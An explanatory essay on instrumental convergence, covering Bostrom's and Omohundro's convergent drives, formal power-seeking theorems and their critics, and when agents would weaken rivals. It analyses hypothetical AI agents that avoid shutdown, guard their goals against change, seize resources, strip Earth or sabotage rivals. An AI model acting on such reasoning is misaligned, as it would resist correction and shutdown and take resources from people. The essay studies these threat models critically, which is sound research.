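# Instrumental convergence: whether agents with opposed final goals would limit rivals' capabilities

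## What are final and instrumental goals, and why would unlike agents seek the same means?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims tend to seek the same means. A hospital, a shipping company and a football club have different purposes, yet money, information and staying in existence help all of them. The idea comes from artificial intelligence (AI) research. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the claim its present form. Both authors wanted to know what one could predict about a very capable machine without knowing its ultimate goals.

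The argument for instrumental convergence applies to one agent at a time, and it is less clear what follows when several such agents share a world. Each might try to weaken the others. Agents with directly opposed goals might even each prefer a world in which everyone, including themselves, can do less. Whether either conclusion holds depends on distinctions that are easy to overlook.

### Final and instrumental goals

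A final goal, which some writers call a terminal goal, is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it values only because it helps to reach a final goal. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why the agent values something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of regular exercise, which someone might value because it promotes health. Asked why health matters, they might name a further benefit, or they might end the questioning by replying that being healthy just is a good way to be. The entry is about what is truly good, whereas a final goal here is whatever an agent in fact values for its own sake, even if it is silly or wicked.

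The same thing can be both a final and an instrumental goal. *Die Aretê des Leibes*, a study of health in Plato's theory of goods, points out that Plato counted health among the goods worth pursuing both for their own sake and for their consequences. Even money, which seems the clearest case of a mere means, can become a final goal. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill compared money to a heap of glittering pebbles, worth only what it will buy, but observed that people often come to want it for itself, sometimes more than they want to spend it. An ordinary saver who is given the house she was saving for has no more reason to save, whereas a miser would keep saving.

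Engineers can build the miser's mistake of treating a means as an end into an AI system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the reward functions used to express human goals to AI systems often mix people's final goals with their instrumental ones. They construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment, meaning that the system pursues something its makers did not want.

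An agent also doesn't need a separate drive to pursue an instrumental goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of airline passengers, who all have tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they are especially fond of tickets. Evolution did give humans separate drives, such as curiosity, for some things that are useful as means. But a machine built only to make paperclips could do without curiosity. It would estimate how many extra paperclips a piece of knowledge was likely to bring, and use that to decide whether to investigate.

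### Utility and expected utility

Most of the arguments about convergence describe an agent's final goals with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome it might lead to, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, all added together:

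EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

An expected-utility maximizer takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total utility when each is weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but a contested one, because it has trouble with risk aversion and with goods that may not be comparable. The theory doesn't limit what an agent may want. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) stresses that it fits any ranking of final outcomes.

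Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes before a deadline. It can start now on its old press and make 1,000, or it can first install a second press. With probability 0.8 the new press works and the machine makes 1,500 paperclips in all; with probability 0.2 the installation fails and leaves time for only 200. The expected utility of installing the press is 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.2 × 200 = 1,240, so the machine installs it, although its utility function contains no term for presses. A machine whose utility was the number of staples it made would make the same choice if it faced the same numbers.

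If there is also a one-in-ten chance that somebody switches the machine off before it has made anything, the expected total drops to 0.9 × 1,240 = 1,116. The machine would give up as many as 124 expected paperclips to remove that risk, even though its utility function has no term for survival either.

Omohundro argues that real agents would behave like this because those that do not are open to exploitation. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and fuel driving in circles. Competitors can profit from such inconsistencies, so a system able to redesign itself would want to remove them first. This argument is probably too strong. Bostrom replies that an agent that expects to meet no shrewd bookmakers has little to lose from a few incoherent beliefs, and saves effort by leaving them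 alone. Tarsney is also sceptical of the exploitation argument, and adopts expected utility because it is the standard assumption in the field. The basic case for convergence does not require full coherence, since an agent that was rather careless with its probabilities would still see that 1,240 is more than 1,000.

### The argument for convergence

Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot, chosen because it sounds harmless. Its goal is to win games of chess. It cannot win if someone unplugs it, and it would play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorts the resulting tendencies into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement, and calls them drives because an agent will act on them unless something counteracts them. Bostrom accepts the underlying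 idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, for example, but people would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's own statement of the thesis has two parts. Some instrumental values are convergent, in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

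1. An agent has some final goal and chooses actions that it expects to further that goal.
2. Certain things, such as staying in operation and having resources, raise the chance of success for nearly any final goal in nearly any situation.
3. So an agent with nearly any final goal has an instrumental reason to secure those things.
4. An intelligent agent will probably notice this reason, and will act on it unless something else outweighs it.

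Critics object most strongly to the last step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Several researchers have tried to prove theorems that connect the two.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. If instead every sufficiently intelligent agent came to care about truth or kindness, for example, the phrase "nearly any final goal" would cover only a few kinds of goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can apply to counting the grains of sand on a beach as readily as to curing a disease. Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support the thesis,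 but Bostrom does not rely on it. It is enough that an agent could have some standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

Bostrom allows for exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible in principle, not how easy they would be to build. If the thesis is right, nobody can infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence. Convergence partly makes up for this, since some of the agent's instrumental goals may be predictable even when its final goals are not. Bostrom mentions two other ways to make predictions, knowing what the designers meant to build and knowing that a digital mind copies a human one, but unlike convergence, both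 require knowledge of where the agent came from.

### Bostrom's five convergent goals

Bostrom begins with self-preservation. An agent whose final goal concerns the future will usually be able to advance that goal later if it still exists. It therefore has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a chess-playing machine that should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off.

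Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent judges possible futures by its current goals, and a later self with different goals would pursue those instead. In Tarsney's example, turning a paperclip maximizer into a paperclip minimizer would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so the maximizer has reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, preserving goals matters more than survival in the ordinary sense. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

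Agents sometimes have reason to change their final goals, and some of these reasons arise only when other agents can observe the change. An agent that cannot get a good deal because nobody trusts it might gain by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake and letting others verify that it does. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent adds to its utility function a wish to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent itself, and then shows its enemies the change to deter them.

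Agents have reason to improve their cognition because better reasoning and information lead to better decisions, but only when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. An agent with reliable advisers, for example, may not need to know much itself. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

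Bostrom uses "technological perfection" to mean finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. Faster algorithms help a program with almost any task, and better engineering helps anyone who has to build things. But Bostrom notes that although mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, handloom weavers who foresaw the loss of their trade may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Whether a technology counts as an improvement therefore depends on whose goals are used to judge it and on who will use it, including any rivals.

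The last item on the list is resource acquisition. Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any purpose, given the technology to use them. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep finding uses for more. Bostrom considers one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for its time. The example depends heavily on that condition, and Bostrom accepts that an agent may do better to leave resources alone when getting them means giving up a lot or when others already hold them.

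Convergence describes what happens by default, and a particular goal can override it. An agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors will not build superconductors, however useful they are to other agents. The Arbital entry also warns against a common mistake, which is to show only that a strategy is better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but that is no reason to buy it when another seller is asking $400. Calling a strategy convergent requires believing that, for most goals, no alternative does better. This is quite plausible for a strategy as broad as "acquire resources", but much less plausible for a narrow one such as digging for them with pickaxes. The same caution applies to claims that attacking a competitor is a convergent strategy.

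### How two agents' goals can be related

The convergence argument does not specify an agent's final goal. When there are two agents, a great deal depends on how their final goals relate.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Both agents rank all outcomes, and all gambles between them, in the same way | Two machines that both want as many paperclips as possible to exist |
| Independent | The goals are statistically unrelated, so knowing one tells nothing about the other | Two machines whose goals come from separate random draws |
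| Competing | The goals differ but need the same scarce resources | A paperclip maker and a staple maker with one stock of steel wire |
| Opposed | The goals rank certain outcomes in reverse order | A paperclip maximizer and a paperclip minimizer |
| Constant-sum | The agents' utilities always add up to the same number, so one gains exactly what the other loses | Two heirs dividing a fixed sum, each caring only about the size of their own share |

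These relations can overlap. Independence depends on where the goals come from, while competition depends on both the goals and the surroundings. If separate random draws give one machine the goal of making paperclips and another the goal of making staples, their goals are independent, but the machines will still compete once wire runs short. Identical goals are rarer than they look. If two machines each aim to maximize the paperclips they make themselves, the same description fits both, but their goals differ because each counts only its own paperclips, and they may well compete for the wire.

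The two pairs of stationery machines differ in what would end their conflict. The paperclip maker objects to staples only because each one uses up wire, so enough wire would end the two makers' conflict. No amount of wire would reconcile the paperclip maximizer and minimizer, because one wants the outcome that the other wants to avoid. If the maximizer's utility is the number of paperclips, n, and the minimizer's is −n, the two always add up to zero. This kind of constant-sum situation is called zero-sum.

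Opposed goals do not have to be constant-sum. Suppose that only three outcomes are possible: 0, 60 or 100 paperclips. The maximizer gives them utilities of 0, 60 and 100. The minimizer tolerates 60 but strongly dislikes 100, so it gives them 10, 9 and 0. Both agents must then choose between 60 paperclips for certain and a coin toss between none and 100. The maximizer values the toss at 50 and the certain outcome at 60, while the minimizer values them at 5 and 9. Both therefore prefer the certain outcome, even though they rank the three possible outcomes in opposite orders.

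Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive when the players rank its outcomes in reverse order. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines strictly competitive and zero-sum games separately, and notes that every zero-sum game is strictly competitive. The three-outcome example shows why a strictly competitive game need not be zero-sum. A theorem in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) states that if the two players also rank all gambles in reverse order, one can rescale their utilities to add up to zero. Rescaling is legitimate because the unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. To establish that two agents have no common interests, one therefore has to know their attitudes to risk as well as how they rank the outcomes.

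### Three separate questions

An agent's capability is the resources, skill, technology and freedom to act that it can use to bring about the outcomes it wants. Three questions about capability are easy to confuse: whether an agent wants more of it for itself, whether it wants its rival to have less, and whether it wants every agent's capability, including its own, to shrink by the same proportion.

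The paperclip maker wants a second press, but it doesn't necessarily want the staple maker to lose its press. It would gain nothing by breaking that press if wire is plentiful, though it might if wire is scarce. An agent would want a rival with identical goals to be more capable, and Arbital lists making sure that other capable agents with similar goals exist as a convergent strategy. Even an agent that wants more capability for itself and less for its rival might not want every agent's capability halved. Halving would take away capability the agent wants to keep as well as capability it may want its rival to lose, and which effect is larger depends on the case. The handloom weavers are an imperfect guide here because the new looms strengthened only their competitors, whereas a proportional change would have improved the weavers' own looms too.

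The convergence argument as stated answers only the first question. Each reason on Bostrom's list compares an agent that has more of something with the same agent having less of it, and treats any rivals as part of the given situation. Omohundro and Bostrom do sometimes go further. Omohundro expects systems to acquire what others own, by trade if that works and by theft or worse if it does not, and Bostrom writes of a reason to eliminate potential threats. But these conclusions need the extra premise that other agents hold something useful or stand in the way. Tarsney, who defends a version of the convergence claim, leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself would also seek to take it from others.

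## Can the convergence argument be proved?

Bostrom refers to "a wide range of final goals" without explaining how to count goals or measure what an agent can do. Since 2016, several researchers have supplied definitions and proved theorems about a single agent in a simplified world. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but object to the definitions, and to the step from a result about most possible goals to a prediction about the agents people will build.

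### A measure of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. It consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. The optimal value of a state, V*, is the discounted total the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the best policy for its reward function.

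The reward function plays the part of the agent's final goal. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average the optimal value over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state s, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite however patient the agent is. The result depends on which reward functions the analyst chooses to average over. For example, if the analyst were certain that the agent wanted only to reach the switched-off state, that state would have the most POWER.

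A simple case shows how the measure behaves. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent stands in a room with n doors, and behind each door is an end state that it can never leave. It will pick the best of the n end states and stay there, so the POWER of the room is the average value of the highest of n random numbers. The chance that all n numbers fall below x is xⁿ, and the average of the highest is therefore

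∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

One door gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and nine give 9/10. Each further door adds less than the one before.

Now put the agent in a corridor that forks. The left branch leads to one end state and the right branch to three. Assume that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so that nothing it passes on the way counts. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent goes right with probability 3/4. If the single end state on the left is shutdown, an agent with a random goal avoids shutdown three times in four, although it has no special attitude towards it. (The right branch also has a POWER of 3/4, but this is a coincidence. With two end states on the left and three on the right, its POWER would be the same and the agent would choose it only 3/5 of the time.)

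Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks POWER if it leads on average to states with more POWER than the alternative does. They show by example that the best policy does not always seek POWER. In the example, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. The other leads more directly to two of the same three, with a POWER of 2/3. The first move is optimal only one time in three, because the best end state is usually one of the two that the agent can reach more directly.

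The measure also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. A lottery player could get rich by picking the right ticket, but nobody would say that the player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version for agents of limited skill. In their example, an environment has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only through a couple of actions hidden among an astronomical number of others. With evenly spread rewards, the agent's score rises with its skill, even though the environment stays the same. It scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five.

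### Most goals

The main theorems do not depend on evenly spread rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four end states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18. A tendency holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many arrangements favour the tendency as oppose it.

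The proof takes each reward function that makes going left better and swaps the reward of the left end state with that of one particular end state on the right, which makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

The swap works only if everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart on the right once the states are relabelled, and the agent has no other route into either branch. This symmetry can be looser for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, because only the states or cycles in which it can settle matter. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any given end state, most reward functions make it optimal for such an agent to settle elsewhere. In their Pac-Man example, a player who walks straight into a ghost is left with a single game-over screen,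 while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. The result concerns only where agents end up, so a robot might still cross the middle of a room even if it would not stay there.

Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their result assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, whereas real agents usually do neither. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimal action in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They extended the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that one can redirect towards other outcomes by changing a setting. These include every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected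 utility of the outcomes.

That class is very large and includes some strange members. An agent that always chose the outcome it liked least would also go right at the fork three times in four, because the lowest of the four rewards is equally likely to be behind any door. The theorems therefore depend more on counting outcomes than on the agent's intelligence. Where one branch holds more outcomes than another, most ways of assigning preferences to outcomes will lead an agent into the larger branch. Much of the later criticism is about whether outcomes are the right thing to count.

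### Regions the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that deals more directly with resources. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent assigns some of its resources to each region and acts there. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take in it, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

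The theorems depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, meaning actions in a region that return all the resources put into them and yield extra, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. If an agent is indifferent to a region where a cheap lunch is available, and the proceeds would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

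In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, and can use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions, and the agent cares about A, which reads 000, but not about H, which reads 101. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn one bit of A to flip another, and ends with a single 1. If it burns all of H, it can flip all three bits of A. Burning all of H is still best if the agent values a 1 in H half as much as a 1 in A, because each bit it burns loses at most a 1 in H and gains a 1 in A.

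If the agent cared more about H, it would stop burning the bits there, but it would then rearrange them to suit itself. Someone who lived in H and liked it as 101 would lose either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to argue against the suggestion that powerful machines would leave people alone because space holds far more energy than Earth. Even with better sources elsewhere, their agent would spare Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, and every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent would trade with the inhabitants only while trade brought in more than force.

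The argument is sound for the agent it describes, but the model leaves out much of what might make it difficult to take resources from region H. The agent plans with complete knowledge and stands outside the world it acts on, so nothing can damage it. The inhabitants of H appear only as part of the region's predictable response to the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits. In effect, the theorem makes the agent's restraint depend on how many resources it would use up by interfering in H, which the model does not estimate.

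### Randomly drawn goals

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards that add up over time or on a universe made of regions. The agent faces a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. Its options at any point in the tree are the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A random draw of the agent's utility function represents ignorance about its goals. The draw must favour no outcome over another, rule out no utility function in advance, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

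A way of ranking positions in the tree can be a convergent goal in one of three grades. It is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every draw that meets the conditions. Tarsney tests four ways of ranking positions by power.

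| Position A gives more power than position B if | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers more than B once the outcomes have been relabelled | Weak |
| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction once the outcomes have been relabelled | Strict |

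The first row covers survival, with some idealization, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could probably bring about the same lottery by doing nothing. It also covers free information, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Money or energy may fall under the second row if having more of it improves the agent's chances whatever the agent's goal is.

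These first results can look trivial. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that if power means an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks, then of course it is useful, but so are birthday candles that have no drawbacks. Tarsney replies that the results also have implications for how much risk agents will accept. If A extends beyond B in every direction, any agent that is not indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach A, which it would not do for something merely harmless to have.

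The more serious difficulty is that real options can seldom be ranked this way. Buying a second press gives the paperclip maker more output later but less wire now. Tarsney proves that no single scale of power for ranking every pair of positions can work. With four possible outcomes, the proof reduces to a choice between two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and then faces equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

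An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three of the outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Both cases are compatible with knowing nothing about which outcomes the agent likes. But easy-to-please agents would choose the first position and hard-to-please agents the second, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about how the agents' utilities are distributed.

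The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could get nearly everything. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent that has it can choose any lottery over outcomes, so both the easily pleased and the demanding agent want it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and most agents would give up a lot or take considerable risks to get it unless they were already doing well. Convergence may predict rather little in a world of many agents where nobody can come close to such power and pursuing it is dangerous. Predicting how one agent will behave therefore depends partly on how strong the others are.

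### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also draws goals at random but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desire for each complete way the world could go is a separate random number. Each number has the same average and is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Given any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, the odds can differ, and Gallow finds three biases.

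The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, and such averages vary less than the numbers themselves. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, her expected utility for an even gamble between four worlds varies half as much as her utility for a single world. On a long list of options, a sure thing is therefore more likely than a gamble to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

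The second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and choose between two prizes later, or change them so that she is certain to take the first prize. Keeping them gives her the higher of two random numbers, while changing them gives her only one. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If a different prize is on offer each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game, Sia will usually wait on the first day. This is not the same as wanting to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If she plays and lives, she faces the same choice again. The bias makes her more likely to play.

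Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive improvement, and concludes that assuming random desires gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fears. The best reply is that none of the worked examples includes an action like gathering resources, and that the even odds apply to comparisons between complete plans, whereas convergence is a claim about first steps. At the fork in the corridor, one complete plan goes left and three go right. Each plan beats each of the others exactly half the time, but the agent still goes right three times in four. If an early investment in tools made many more futures reachable, most agents with random goals might choose it for the same reason.

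The reply is convincing against the even-odds result, but it does not settle how strong the tendency is. Gallow's first bias may work in the opposite direction, because the results of new technology are hard to foresee and a plan that relies on it leaves more to chance. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without describing the agent's situation in some detail. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". Someone who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

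### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue also applies to the theorems. Money would help with many of Thorstad's projects, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

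A defender can answer that scruples are final goals, so the theorems already include agents that have them. Tarsney considers agents with an aversion to seeking power. Because such agents are possible, a random agent is not certain to seek power. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, and the weaker grades of convergence may still hold. Tarsney adds that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

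Thorstad's better objection is that this answer assumes we know nothing about which reward functions are likely, when we do know something. Suppose someone gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers describes a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of arrangements of values that favour wicked acts, without making those arrangements more probable. Similarly, the share of shuffled reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown may differ from the share of trained systems that would avoid it.

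Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they suspect that arrangements that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Their suspicion about training is reasonable, but the theorems do not prove it.

Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on the way one counts states. Thorstad's example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has a very easy remedy, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. The second answer is surely right, so what matters is how many outcomes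 differ in ways the agent is likely to care about, not how many states there are. A working machine can ordinarily bring about far more such differences than one that is switched off, so there is probably still reason to expect it to avoid shutdown, but that reason now relies on an assumption about goals that the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step, the claim that acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, which requires a baseline for comparison. Using the probability of success if the agent does nothing fails when doing nothing is the best way to succeed. For example, a department may be set to appoint a job applicant unless it hears from them again. Using the probability before the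 action fails too. Sharadin describes an academic who will probably publish regularly and so has about a 91 per cent chance of tenure. Publishing only occasionally would lower the chance to 75 per cent, so by this standard it works against the goal, even though it is far better than never publishing.

Sharadin's preferred solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. On this account, the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor a rival one that defines promotion by a kind of fit, instead of by probability, supports the alarming conclusion.

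The objection exposes a gap in Bostrom's wording and resembles Arbital's warning about the $20,000 plane ticket. It weakens the formal results much less, because they already compare one option with another, such as right with left or one position in a decision tree with a second.

### Reward and goals

Turner later cautioned that reward plays different roles in the theorems and in machine learning. In the theorems, the agent tries to maximize the reward function, whereas a training algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust a network, strengthening whatever behaviour came before the reward. The trained network need not pursue reward, or even represent it. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore predicts that trained policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward function used in training.

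Experiments show that a trained agent's goal can differ from its reward function. In one that Thorstad cites, an agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and later, in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A count of possible reward functions would not have predicted this, because the agent's goal was not its reward function. However, the agent had still acquired a goal of some kind, and a system that plans ahead might have convergent reasons to serve it. Turner's warning therefore weakens the inference from "most reward functions" to "most trained systems" without showing that trained systems are free of the tendency. Experiments are needed to find out which goals training tends to produce.

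The theorems support only a tendency that depends on the agent's surroundings and goals. In the forked corridor, the figure of 3/4 came from assuming that there were three end states on one side and one on the other, and that the agent's goal was equally likely to favour any of them. If each side had one end state, the figure would be 1/2. If training gave nine agents in ten a goal that the left end state served best, at most one in ten would go right, however many end states the right branch had. Predicting what a real agent will do requires a description of its surroundings and an estimate of its likely goals, neither of which the theorems provide.

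The theorems also reveal little about how agents would treat rivals. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and Tarsney leaves the question open. In all these models only one agent makes choices, so the theorems, like the informal argument, cover only what an agent wants for itself.

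## When does seeking power for oneself mean weakening others?

Tarsney ends by asking how far an agent that seeks power for itself must also seek to disempower others, and leaves the question for later work. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about, and one agent can sometimes have a great deal of power without anyone else having less. For example, some friends ordering a pizza might all like mushrooms and green peppers, but be so deferential that if one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any pizza by asking for it.

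This arrangement ends once the friends want different things and stop giving way to each other. If one of them can guarantee anchovies whatever the others do, nobody else can guarantee a pizza without them. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous in such cases, and that an agent seeking it will therefore try to disempower others to some extent. How rivalrous it is depends on the agents' environment as well as their goals. For example, friends who disagree about toppings could order separate pizzas and each control their own.

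Bostrom also leaves the question open. Several claims in *The Superintelligent Will* apply only to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent that faces no significant rivals and can set global policy alone. A singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that helped it shape the world, and for a very wide range of goals it would keep acquiring resources without limit. An agent with competitors of similar strength might not find that worthwhile. Bostrom adds that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates an agent's reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

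One complication is the handloom weavers' reasons for opposing mechanized looms. Another is that rivals can affect how much capability an agent wants for itself. Bostrom suggests that a world government unsure of its own stability might not develop technology that would help rebels, even if the technology had good uses. It would give up some of its own capability to prevent rivals from arising.

### Four reasons to weaken a rival

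An agent that wants more capability for itself could come to want a rival to have less, for at least four reasons. Each reason holds only under certain conditions.

| Reason | What the agent gains | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a rival's resources | More means to its own goal | The resources are scarce, and force costs less than trade or finding more elsewhere |
| Denying a rival access | Less competition for something both need | The agent controls a bottleneck, and the rival has no good substitute |
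| Removing a threat | Safety from attack, theft or shutdown | The rival can reach the agent, and attack is cheaper than defence |
| Preventing a new rival | Safety from agents that do not exist yet | The agent can foresee the newcomer and stop it |

Suppose the paperclip maker could spend 30 spools of wire on a raid. With probability 0.7 it captures the staple maker's 100 spools, and with probability 0.3 it fails and loses another 50 in retaliation. The expected gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 − 30 = 25 spools, so the raid is better than doing nothing. But if the same 30 spools would buy a machine that produces 80 new ones, the net gain is 50, and the machine is the better choice. Taking a rival's wire makes sense only if wire is scarce enough that no such alternative exists.

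Denying a rival access to resources can make sense even when the agent also loses by it. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics of sabotage, gives the examples of retreating armies that burn crops and companies that sell their best assets to deter a hostile buyer. The army could have eaten the crops if it had stayed, but it would rather burn them than let the enemy eat them.

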